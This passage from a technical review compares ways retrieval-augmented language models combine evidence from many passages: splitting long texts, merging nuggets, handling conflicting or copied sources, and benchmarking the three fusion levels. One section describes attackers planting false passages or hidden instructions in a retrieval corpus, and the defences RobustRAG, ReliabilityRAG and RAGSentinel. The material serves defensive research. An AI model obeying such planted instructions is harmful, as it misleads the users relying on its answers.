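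The growth assumption is essential. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, assume instead that accuracy decays exponentially with length *n*:

$$A(n) = A_0\, \rho^{\,n/K}$$

Here *A*₀ is the peak accuracy, *K* the context window and ρ a decay factor of at most 1. The logarithm of accuracy falls linearly with length, so doubling the length doubles the drop in log accuracy. Suppose length alone cuts a single reading to 80% of its peak accuracy. Each of ten chunks then keeps 97.8%, but if the answer depends on all ten being right, splitting gains nothing, because 0.978 to the tenth power is again 80%. Splitting still helps with lookups, where one chunk has to supply the answer and the others only have to avoid producing a competing one.

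The assumption of a fixed loss per chunk can also fail because the merger's input grows with the number of chunks. At 500 tokens per note, 16 chunks produce 8,000 tokens of input, but 1,250 chunks produce 625,000, and the merger is then a single model reading a long text. A collapse step avoids this but adds another round in which facts can disappear. When a task requires comparisons between chunks, the task loss also has no fixed limit per chunk.

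### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six tasks with 128,000 tokens of text and chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table compares the score from reading the whole text in one prompt with the best score from splitting it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the measure differs by task.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole | GPT-4o-mini, split | Llama-3.1-70B, whole | Llama-3.1-70B, split |
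|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the *k*-th largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarise a text | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Splitting helped on five tasks. On the number task, both smaller models beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 on the whole list. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because it shows the best of up to seven chunk sizes. Llama's score on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.15 to 0.46 depending on the chunk size. Xu and colleagues found that trying each size on five documents was usually enough to pick a good one.

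Character inference is the exception. Clues to who is speaking are spread across the whole script, and Llama's score dropped from 0.17 with 64,000-token chunks to 0.04 with 1,000-token chunks. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference. Xu and colleagues conclude that the task itself is hard to split.

*LLM×MapReduce* had a different result on dialogue from the same benchmark. With structured notes, Qwen2-72B's score, as judged by two people, rose from 23.0 to 46.5, though Llama-3-70B reached only 17.5. The two studies used different texts and scoring, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the loss comes from the notes rather than the task.

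The results only partly support the assumption about growth. On key lookup, GPT-4o-mini's loss (the negative logarithm of its accuracy) more than tripled as the length doubled, from 0.15 at 64,000 tokens to 0.51 at 128,000. GPT-4o made no mistakes on that task at any length. On the number task, GPT-4o's loss slightly less than doubled, from 0.62 to 1.11.

### Newer models

All of those models date from 2024. *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark in which the model must classify many items in a long text and then count or compare them, includes results for newer models. GPT-5 scored 85.6% at 8,000 tokens and 46.4% at 128,000, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.9% to 62.4%. Scores on this kind of task still fall as the text gets longer. But each doubling of the text increased both models' loss by a factor of 1.1 to 1.8, always less than 2, so the theorem's growth assumption doesn't hold for them over this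 range.

Splitting can still help if each chunk is cheap enough to process. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the text as a variable in a programming environment. GPT-5 writes code that cuts it up, sends the pieces to the smaller GPT-5-mini and combines the results. On 50 *Oolong* tasks with 131,000 tokens each, this method scored 56.0, compared with 44.0 for GPT-5 reading everything at once. It scored 36.0 when GPT-5 could write code but not call GPT-5-mini.

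They also wrote 20 questions that require comparing nearly every pair of entries in the text. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on its own and 58.0 with one level of calls. The smaller calls can give each entry a short label, and code can then go through the pairs without error. As with finding the two smallest numbers, a task that involves every chunk can still be split if short notes hold what the merger needs.

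Adding levels of splitting can help or hurt, depending on the model. With three levels, GPT-5 rose to 76.0 on the pair questions. When Zhang and colleagues added a second level, Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 48.0 to 26.0 on the ordinary *Oolong* tasks, because it often wrote faulty code and the extra calls multiplied the faults. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports similar trouble, with redundant calls increasing the running time and the number of tokens. Roy and colleagues replaced the model's own code with fixed operations for splitting, mapping and merging. Their system beat the free-form version in 29 of 36 comparisons and ran three to four times as fast.

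Part of the benefit may come from code rather than splitting the text. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists GPT-5 results on 199 *Oolong* samples of up to 4 million tokens: 59.2% with the full text in one prompt, 64.4% with recursive calls and 71.8% with an ordinary coding agent.

Splitting a text may help only once it is long enough, and even then a gain isn't guaranteed. *LCM* (2026) found that an agent that processes items in parallel calls had no advantage over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, below 32,000 tokens, but a stable advantage above that. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer questions about PDFs. Accuracy was 42.6 points lower on documents of 125 to 150 pages than on those of 50 to 75, mostly because the longer ones exceeded the interface's limit and the requests failed. Splitting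 the documents into chunks under the limit and combining the answers recovered none of that loss.

### Merging claims instead of answers

A system can also merge units smaller than an answer. Researchers call a single piece of relevant information a nugget. In the bridge example, "opened in 1937" and "1,280 metres long" would be separate nuggets, so the system could take each from a different passage.

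*GINGER* (Łajewska and Balog, 2025) builds long answers this way. GPT-4 marks the relevant spans in each passage, and a topic model groups spans about the same aspect of the question. A reranker orders the groups, and GPT-4 condenses each top group into one sentence. A final call can rewrite the sentences into smoother prose.

They scored the answers on questions from TREC RAG'24, a public evaluation campaign, by the share of essential nuggets that each contained. Three language models acted as judges, and the scores are their averages:

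| Method | Passages | Length limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 5 | About 100 words | 0.442 |
| GINGER | 5 | 3 sentences | 0.362 |
| GINGER | 10 | 400 words | 0.502 |
| GINGER | 20 | 400 words | 0.568 |

Łajewska and Balog conclude that working with nuggets makes the system strong. But with five passages, GINGER did worse than the single prompt, and it did better only with more passages and a longer answer. A fair test would give the single prompt 20 passages and 400 words as well. The rewriting step barely changed the score (0.377 with it, 0.362 without), so smoothing the prose didn't remove any facts from the answer.

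*Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Crucible, which turns nuggets into questions such as "How many Roundup cases has Bayer lost so far?", with answers. Crucible merges duplicates, keeps the 20 best, and then searches the retrieved documents again for a sentence that supports each one. This second pass partly repairs the loss of granularity, because the model reads each document with questions drawn from other documents. The report consists of the best sentence for each nugget, and every sentence cites exactly one document.

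The test set was the report-writing task of TREC NeuCLIR 2024, whose questions and reference nuggets people had written by hand:

| System | Reference nuggets covered | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible | 0.584 | 0.595 |
| Crucible with a checking step | 0.562 | 0.932 |
| BulletPoints, which extracts text | 0.508 | 0.835 |
| GINGER with GPT-4o | 0.230 | 0.450 |
| GPT Researcher, a search agent | 0.177 | 0.571 |

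Crucible covered more than twice as many reference nuggets as GINGER. The citation comparison is less fair, because GINGER's released code produces no citations and Dietz and colleagues had to assign them afterwards.

Crucible's jump from 0.595 to 0.932 should also be read with caution, because the checking step discards sentences using the same prompts that the automatic judge later applies. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Insider Knowledge* and reached near-perfect scores by giving Crucible the judge's prompts or the reference nuggets. The version without the checking step is the safer guide, and its citations were only slightly better than GPT Researcher's. Even that version imitates the judge's question-and-answer format, which may help its coverage score.

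Smaller units don't solve the multi-hop problem by themselves. Each nugget still comes from one passage, so the birthplace of the bridge's designer is kept only if some step queries for it.

### The cost in model calls

For *n* passages, voting and confidence selection take *n* calls, and MapReduce takes *n* + 1 plus any collapse steps. Suppose a question of 20 tokens comes with 20 passages of 500 tokens, and each note is 100 tokens long. The map calls read 10,400 tokens and the reduce call about 2,000 more, compared with 10,020 for a single prompt, so input rises by about a quarter. The larger change is in output, because the model writes 2,000 tokens of notes before the answer, and providers usually charge several times more per token for output than for input.

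Two things offset this. The map calls can run at the same time, so the wait is roughly one map call plus the reduce call, and a small, cheap model can do the mapping, which covers most of the reading. Zhou and colleagues timed 20 inputs of 128,000 tokens and found that their method on two graphics processors was faster than reading each input in a single prompt on four.

Merging nuggets takes more model calls. GINGER needs one call per passage, one per summarised group and one for the optional rewrite. Crucible checks every nugget against every document, so 20 nuggets and 100 documents take on the order of 2,000 calls, and the work of finding duplicate nuggets grows with the square of the number of documents. Dietz and colleagues built Crucible to study quality and suggest ways to find duplicates with less compute. Letting a model plan the splitting makes the cost harder to predict. Zhang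 and colleagues paid an average of $0.43 per *Oolong* task, with a standard deviation of $0.85, against $0.14 for GPT-5 alone.

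## What each level does when sources disagree

Answer-level fusion makes a contradiction easy to spot because the partial answers stay separate until the merge, but the merge still has to resolve it. Suppose the search for the bridge's opening year returns five passages. Two local archives, each working from its own records, correctly give 1937. Three news sites give 1936 because they copied the same mistaken press release.

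### One contradiction at three levels

When both sources are in a single prompt, the model attends to both years and writes one of them without recording why, which leaves researchers to work out the rule from experiments. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people and places, so that the models could not answer from memory. When each table named its source, most models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

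Repetition reversed that preference. When Schuster and colleagues set two identical social media tables against one government table, every model switched to the social media answer. The average shift in probability was 34 points when two different users had posted the table, 30 when the same user had posted it twice, and only 6 when both users were listed above a single copy. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Most models rarely chose the option to reply that the question can't be answered. These were forced-choice questions with no step-by-step reasoning, so a frontier model that reasons before answering may do better.

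With token-level averaging, both years keep some probability until the system picks a token. Suppose each run gives the year in its own passage a probability of 0.9 and the other year 0.1. With equal weights, 1936 gets (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.58 and 1937 gets 0.42. For 1937 to win, each archive passage needs more than 1.5 times the weight of each copy. Under REPLUG's formula, the archive passages' cosine similarity would have to be about 0.41 higher, which is unlikely among passages that all rank near the top. With only one passage on each side, even a small difference in weight decides which year is more probable. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give the two years 0.508 and 0.492, so a system that samples tokens would write each year about half the time.

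PCED takes each token from the highest-scoring run, so three identical passages have no more influence than one. The year depends on which passage scores highest.

A majority vote picks 1936, three to two. In the earlier example, a vote among five passages, each right 60% of the time, was right 68% of the time only because their errors were independent. Here the three copies of the press release are right or wrong together and always form a majority, so the archives never affect the result and the vote is right only when the press release is, 60% of the time. With one vote per source, at least two of the three voters are right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65% of the time.

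### Counting sources instead of passages

Dependence is often partial, as when a reporter rewrites a press release and adds one interview. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for this case. If the errors of *k* sources are normally distributed with the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the sources are worth this many independent ones:

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

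Three sources with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.15 independent sources, and no number of them is worth more than 1.25.

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. This is a lower bound because the sample left out many articles that may match ones it included. Most of the matches checked came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndicated content.

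They then asked four models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true, after showing them news reports that made the claims. The table gives the percentage of claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, labelled as one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
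| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the label. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. With the label, it accepted no false claims, but it also accepted no true claims about invented people, so it treated the label as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one.

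Removing copies before the model reads the evidence worked better. In a test on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when given every report. When given one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims, and the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

Simply counting the groups is much less safe. The text-matching detector caught 92% of lightly edited copies, but a copy it misses looks like a second source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%. In a simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparent sources let through 57% of the copied lies.

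When phi4 reworded 200 articles, the text-matching detector linked none of them to the originals. A second test, which checks whether a report adds new names, dates or figures, caught 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the pairs of reports in which two outlets had used the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. If the three news sites had each added a local quote, a system would probably still count them as three sources.

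### RobustRAG: limiting what one false passage can do

An attacker can plant a false passage in a document collection and word it so that the search system ranks it highly for a particular question. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG as a defence. The model reads each passage separately, so a false passage can corrupt only one partial result, and the system then merges the results in one of two ways.

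The first merges keywords, which is a form of answer-level fusion. The system counts how many partial answers contain each keyword, discards the rare ones, and asks the model to answer from the rest without seeing the passages. For short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least a fifth of the partial answers, or in three if that is fewer. With ten partial answers the threshold is two, so the system discards a name that appears only in the false passage. The bridge example has five partial answers, so the threshold is one and the system keeps both years. The final prompt lists the keywords without their counts, so the model has to choose between 1936 and 1937 from parametric knowledge.

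One token-level system runs the model separately on each passage and adds up the next-token probabilities at each decoding step. A passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so if the other passages put the leading token more than 1 ahead of the next, a single false passage can't change which token is chosen. For long answers, if the lead is too small, the system uses the token that the model predicts without any passages.

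Xiang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on 100 questions from each of two sets, one of them about recent news (RealtimeQA). Each question had ten passages. The table gives accuracy with clean passages and with one that argued for a wrong answer:

| Method | RealtimeQA, clean | RealtimeQA, one false | Natural Questions, clean | Natural Questions, one false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 61 | 9 | 57 | 33 |
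| Keyword merging | 64 | 64 | 56 | 55 |
| Merging during decoding | 61 | 60 | 53 | 51 |

In tests of one kind of attack on RealtimeQA, one false passage in ten ruined the single prompt's accuracy, while both versions of RobustRAG lost almost none. Xiang and colleagues also calculated that, with keyword merging, 34% of RealtimeQA answers would stay correct whatever a single false passage contained.

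That guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are false, because useful honest passages can then never outnumber them. Keyword merging also suits short answers better than long ones. On clean biographies, a language model graded it 62.2 out of 100, against 71.8 for a single prompt and 70.6 for merging during decoding.

### Successors to RobustRAG

Later systems use the separate readings to decide which passages to trust, then give the original text of those passages to the model in one prompt. ReliabilityRAG, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, gets an answer from each passage and uses a second model to test every pair of answers for contradiction. It keeps the largest set of passages with no contradictions, and if two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher search rankings. They tested GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, then hid instructions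 for the model in the lowest-ranked one:

| Method | Natural Questions, clean | Natural Questions, attacked | Biographies, clean | Biographies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 66.6 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG nearly matched the single prompt on clean passages and remained robust under attack, including on long answers. It would still fail on the bridge question. The three copies form the largest set without contradictions, so the system would discard both archives.

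RAGSentinel (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the hidden state of a separate small model, rather than comparing answers. It removes the passages whose effect differs most from that of the majority and puts up to half of the original passages in the prompt. The paper also retests RobustRAG with newer models and on multi-hop questions. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B and clean passages, a single prompt scored 76%, RobustRAG 55% and RAGSentinel 61%. With one false passage, the scores were 43%, 64% and 60%.

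RobustRAG lost 21 points on clean passages because it reads each passage separately, which hurts when an answer needs facts from several. Its higher score under attack is probably noise, since each test had only 100 questions. RAGSentinel was no more accurate than RobustRAG under attack, but it gave the attacker's chosen answer 6% of the time, compared with 23% for RobustRAG.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) takes a related approach, sampling groups of three passages and combining their embeddings. All of these methods rely on accurate passages outnumbering false ones. RAGSentinel's proof assumes that fewer than half are false, and ReliabilityRAG's assumes at most a fifth.

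### When more than one answer is right

A filter that keeps only the majority view can also remove correct answers. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces the RAMDocs data set to test such cases. It has 500 ambiguous questions, with an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents each. About 1.7 of those documents are irrelevant or contain a planted error, and some correct answers have more supporting documents than others. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and none of the planted ones.

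MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent. Each agent answers from its document alone, and an aggregator (another call to the same model) writes a combined answer with an explanation. The agents read the combined answer and explanation, and can defend or revise their own answers. The process runs for up to three rounds and stops early if no agent changes its answer.

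The table compares a single prompt with MADAM-RAG. FaithEval's documents contain planted errors, and each question has one correct answer. AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions and no planted errors.

| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

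MADAM-RAG scored highest in every comparison, but its gains were smallest on RAMDocs, which combines both problems. Llama's gain there was 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500. Debate accounts for only part of the benefit. On FaithEval, the later rounds of debate added 5.3 points of Llama's 15.8-point gain, and the rest came from reading the documents separately and combining the answers.

Wang and colleagues also varied how many documents supported each of two correct answers. When one answer had a single document and the other had up to three, accuracy with a single prompt fell by as much as 8 points, because the model tended to leave out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's accuracy was steadier, since each agent argues from its own document however many others disagree.

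### Frequently mentioned wrong answers

Sometimes the most common answer is the correct answer to a slightly different question. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (Hsia, Lipton and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a question about the original Broadway production of *Wicked*. The right answer is Kristin Chenoweth, but the retrieved web pages mention Ariana Grande, from the film, more often.

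One experiment tested whether frequency itself misleads the model by replacing passages that supported the right answer with ones that supported the wrong answer, while keeping the question, the possible answers and the neutral passages fixed. The model then chose the wrong answer 1.4 to 9.7 times as often across all 15 combinations of question set and method.

The proposed remedy, Joint Constraint Aggregation (JCA), first lists the conditions in the question, such as "original Broadway production". It then uses the passages to check every candidate against each condition, and compares these written checks to choose an answer. On one set of questions where the passages mentioned a wrong candidate more often than the right one, Llama 4 Scout scored 82.3% with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 92.5% with JCA. On questions that depend on a date, it scored 64.3% with ordinary prompting and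 79.8% with JCA.

JCA's advantage nearly disappeared with a reasoning model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 87.4% on the date questions with step-by-step prompting and 90.3% with JCA, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tests always included the right answer among the candidates, which a real system can't guarantee. JCA also wouldn't help with the bridge's opening year, because 1936 and 1937 both meet every condition in the question.

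### Passages against memory

A passage can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge. When Metales and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on false claims about well-known facts, it accepted 6% of them with no report, 16% after three copies of a report and 31% after three reports in different words. Under the same conditions, it accepted 6%, 11% and 41% of true updates to such facts. The model usually kept to what it had learned in training, and the reports raised its acceptance of both true updates and false claims.

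*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a false answer more readily when they already consider it plausible, so a model that half remembers 1936 is especially easy to mislead with a passage that gives 1936. Telling the model to trust the documents doesn't solve this. In *RAG-Stress* (2026), that instruction made two small models follow edited passages more often, with no clear gain in corrected answers. Contrastive decoding, which gives the passages more influence relative to the model's memory, carries the same risk when a passage is wrong.

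### When to present both sides

An answer should include both sides if the question has several correct answers, if it asks about a matter of opinion, or if the evidence can't settle a factual dispute. It should give only one side if the other source is out of date, is known to be wrong, or answers a different question. For the bridge, a good answer would give 1937 and note that some news reports repeat an earlier date from a press release.

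Voting and confidence selection can't produce that answer because they return one candidate. Token-level averaging is unlikely to, because each run reads a passage that gives only one year and assigns low probability to a continuation like "but other sources give". A model that reads all the passages or all the partial answers can write it, but only if it has information that the three reports share a source.

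Models often misjudge which kind of conflict they face. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash handled conflicting opinions as expected in only 36.2% of cases. Its errors included presenting a single viewpoint or strongly favouring one. When the sources agreed, or when newer information had replaced older, the model often expressed doubt or listed several possible answers when one was enough.

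## Direct comparisons of the three levels on factual accuracy

To show which level gives the most accurate answers, an experiment must give the same model the same passages and change only how the system combines them. Most tests in the earlier sections compared a new method with a plain prompt or a closely related method. A few compared two or three levels, and their results depend heavily on the model and the kind of question.

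### Two early formulas

The oldest comparison is between the two formulas in the paper that introduced RAG. RAG-Token averages the predictions from separate passages at every token, and RAG-Sequence averages the probabilities of whole answers. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned a model for each formula and measured exact match on four question sets:

| Question set | RAG-Token | RAG-Sequence |
|---|---|---|
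| Natural Questions | 44.1 | 44.5 |
| TriviaQA | 55.2 | 56.8 |
| WebQuestions | 45.5 | 45.2 |
| CuratedTrec | 50.0 | 52.2 |

The largest gap is 2.2 points, on one of the two smallest sets. Such small gaps make sense for answers of a few words, since the formulas are identical when the answer is a single token.

RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token differed more on longer outputs, and each did better on one task. On search queries that call for a full-sentence answer, RAG-Sequence scored 44.2 on BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. RAG-Token scored 41.5, about the same as the underlying model without passages (41.6). RAG-Token was better at writing quiz clues, which Lewis and colleagues attribute to clues often containing two separate facts that can come from different passages.

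Neither formula ever puts two passages in the same prompt, so this record says nothing about context-level fusion.

### Models trained on one passage at a time

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, compared reading ten passages separately with reading them together. They first trained a retriever and Mistral-7B jointly to maximise the same sum over passages that RAG-Sequence uses (marginalisation).

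Summing over all 24 million passages takes too much computation, so Cao and colleagues tried three approximations. The original RAG method sums over only the top ten. VRAG adds a second retriever that takes both the question and the correct answer as input, which makes it easier to find useful passages during training. Their own method, JSA-RAG, also has this second retriever, but accepts or rejects each passage it proposes based on scores from the first retriever and the language model. The accepted passages then serve as training labels.

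At test time, each model wrote one answer per passage, and the system kept the answer with the highest product of retriever weight and answer probability. This is answer-level selection. Cao and colleagues then froze the retriever, joined the ten passages in one prompt and trained Mistral further on prompts of that kind. The table gives exact match:

| Training method | Natural Questions, separate | Natural Questions, joined | TriviaQA, separate | TriviaQA, joined |
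|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten sum (RAG) | 50.52 | 51.10 | 72.82 | 74.84 |
| VRAG | 49.03 | 51.99 | 72.26 | 75.54 |
| JSA-RAG | 51.05 | 52.35 | 75.23 | 76.11 |

Joining the passages raised scores in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.3 points. The model's earlier training also mattered less when the passages were joined. On TriviaQA, the gap between the best and worst training methods shrank from 3.0 points to 1.3.

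The comparison favoured the joined prompt because the model received extra training with it, and no control received the same amount of extra training on separate passages. The selection rule was also a weak form of answer-level fusion, because it ignores agreement between passages. Suppose three passages each give "1937" a product of 0.15 and a fourth gives "1936" a product of 0.20. Adding the products favours 1937 by 0.45 to 0.20, but the rule keeps 1936.

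A similar selection rule was only slightly less accurate than token-level fusion in two trained systems that answer questions about images. Both systems normally produce an answer from each passage and keep the most confident one. When Kim and colleagues replaced this step with RMCD, which adds up the logits from all the passages with weights based on relevance, accuracy on the 5,000 questions of OK-VQA rose from 51.2 to 51.9 in one system and from 62.1 to 63.1 in the other.

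### Ninety passages at all three levels

Corallo and Papotti ran one of the few tests that cover all three levels. Every method received the same 90 passages per question. The context-level method put them all in one prompt. The token-level method was PCED, which takes each token from the passage that best supports it. The answer-level method was MapReduce, in which the model summarises each passage and then answers from the summaries. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer. PCED has three versions that score relevance differently, and its figures are for the one that uses embedding similarity.

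| Question set | Mistral-Nemo, one prompt | Mistral-Nemo, PCED | Mistral-Nemo, MapReduce | Llama-3.1-8B, one prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, PCED | Llama-3.1-8B, MapReduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76 | 81 | 62 | 79 | 85 | 50 |
| HotpotQA | 64 | 66 | 56 | 66 | 64 | 41 |
| MuSiQue | 28 | 34 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 8 |
| QAMPARI | 74 | 71 | 85 | 86 | 76 | 68 |
| QUEST | 19 | 54 | 42 | 44 | 40 | 41 |
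| Average | 52.2 | 61.2 | 54.2 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 41.6 |

The ranking changes with the model. With Mistral, PCED leads the single prompt by nine points on average, but seven of those nine come from QUEST. With Llama, the single prompt is one point ahead. All the scores are whole numbers, which suggests 100 questions per set, so a gap of five points is probably five questions. Each method had only one run.

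The most consistent result is on Natural Questions, where one passage usually contains the answer. PCED beat the single prompt there by five points with Mistral and six with Llama.

Corallo and Papotti report that PCED beat the single prompt in 11 of 16 settings. In six of the settings, the model learns from worked examples rather than retrieved passages, and PCED won five of those. It won six of the ten question-answering settings. On their poster, they say more modestly that PCED is "sometimes surpassing full context".

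### Why MapReduce did badly

MapReduce was far behind on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but the test used a weak version of it. The prompt for the first step was to summarise the documents "concisely, focusing on the key points and main ideas", and Corallo and Papotti don't mention including the question. Such a summary can easily leave out the one date or name needed to answer the question.

There was also little to gain from summarising, because HotpotQA passages average 74 tokens and either model can read 90 of them (about 6,700 tokens) in one prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that structured notes greatly improved MapReduce on tasks that require combining information. Corallo and Papotti's baseline did not use such notes, so its scores are probably lower than answer-level fusion can achieve.

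The exception is QAMPARI, where MapReduce had the best score with Mistral (85) and the worst with Llama (68). Corallo and Papotti suggest that combining many documents helps with these questions, whose answers are lists of items from different documents. But Mistral scored 75 with only the top passage and 74 with all 90. One passage can't supply the whole list, so the score probably gives credit for naming only some of the items. If so, a high score on QAMPARI doesn't show that a method combined many documents well.

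### The choice of rule within a level

The two other token-level rules that Corallo and Papotti tried with Llama, averaging the predictions and multiplying them, bring the comparison to five methods for the same model and passages:

| Method | Level | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Context | 66 | 79 |
| PCED | Token | 64 | 85 |
| Weighted average | Token | 56 | 87 |
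| Weighted product | Token | 46 | 85 |
| MapReduce | Answer | 41 | 50 |

On Natural Questions, all three token-level rules beat the single prompt by six to eight points. On HotpotQA, the single prompt beats all three, which score from 46 to 64. The 18-point gap between the best and worst rules is much larger than the two-point gap between PCED and the single prompt. An experiment that tests only plain averaging could therefore make token-level fusion look much worse on multi-hop questions than one that tests PCED.

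The number of passages also matters. According to the poster, two other averaging methods, CLeHe and LeEns, lost accuracy on HotpotQA with more passages, while PCED's accuracy stayed stable. The same methods might therefore rank differently with five passages than with 90.

### When only one passage is relevant

Kim and colleagues' main test is also a three-way comparison, on questions about photographs. The retriever for their InfoSeek tests looks for Wikipedia articles that match the photograph, so if the first article is about the right building or animal, the others are often about similar-looking ones. Each question had five articles. The answer-level methods were a majority vote and a rule that keeps the most confident answer. These are the scores on InfoSeek's 73,600 validation questions:

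| Model | Top article only | One prompt | Vote | Most confident | RMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 (38B) | 20.7 | 22.3 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 22.9 |
| BLIP-2 (T5-XXL) | 19.3 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 21.0 |
| BLIP-2 (T5-XL) | 17.4 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 18.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 18.9 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
| BLIP-2 (OPT 6.7B) | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

For every model, voting did worse than reading only the top article. With InternVL, it scored only half a point more than using no articles at all (13.3). A vote gives the fifth article the same weight as the first, although the retriever ranks the first as more relevant. If five articles about different objects lead to five different answers, the vote is a tie and the system picks at random, so it picks the top article's answer one time in five.

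RMCD has the highest score in every row, but with LLaVA, a simpler method that isn't in the table scored 19.6, against 19.2 for RMCD. The simpler method contrasts the top article with no article and ignores the other four.

To separate the effect of fusion from that of retrieval, Kim and colleagues repeated the test with the correct article always in first place. They used BLIP-2 with T5-XXL:

| Method | Ordinary retrieval | Correct article first | Gain |
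|---|---|---|---|
| Top article only | 19.3 | 36.3 | 17.0 |
| One prompt, five articles | 18.7 | 22.1 | 3.4 |
| Vote | 12.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Most confident | 15.5 | 26.8 | 11.3 |
| RMCD | 21.0 | 38.0 | 17.0 |

With only the correct article in its prompt, the model scored 36.3. Adding four more articles lowered the score to 22.1, which suggests that better retrieval can do little for a model that is easily distracted. RMCD, which reads each article in a separate run, avoided this loss even though it gave the next article in the list as much weight as the correct one. It scored only 1.7 points higher than the model did with the correct article alone, so the other articles added very little.

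A similar explanation applies to Corallo and Papotti's test on text. They gave Qwen3-8B each question's own document plus two random documents from other questions. PCED, again with embedding similarity, beat the single prompt on eight of nine tasks, including HotpotQA (62.6 against 56.3) and MuSiQue (33.3 against 25.3).

Both sets contain multi-hop questions, but one document appears to hold all the evidence for each question, so a single run can read every fact it needs. PCED's advantage probably comes from keeping the two irrelevant documents out of that run, not from connecting facts in different passages. In the test with 90 passages, where the evidence lay in separate ones, PCED beat the single prompt on HotpotQA by two points with Mistral and lost by two with Llama.

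### Larger models

The InfoSeek results also suggest that overload shrinks as models improve. InternVL, the largest of the five models, scored 1.6 points higher with five articles in a prompt than with the top article alone, while the other four scored 0.6 to 5.3 points lower. RMCD's lead over the single prompt was 0.6 points for InternVL and 2.3 to 6.0 for the rest. On the simplest questions of Encyclopedic-VQA, the lead ranged from 0.5 points for InternVL to 13.9 for the weakest model.

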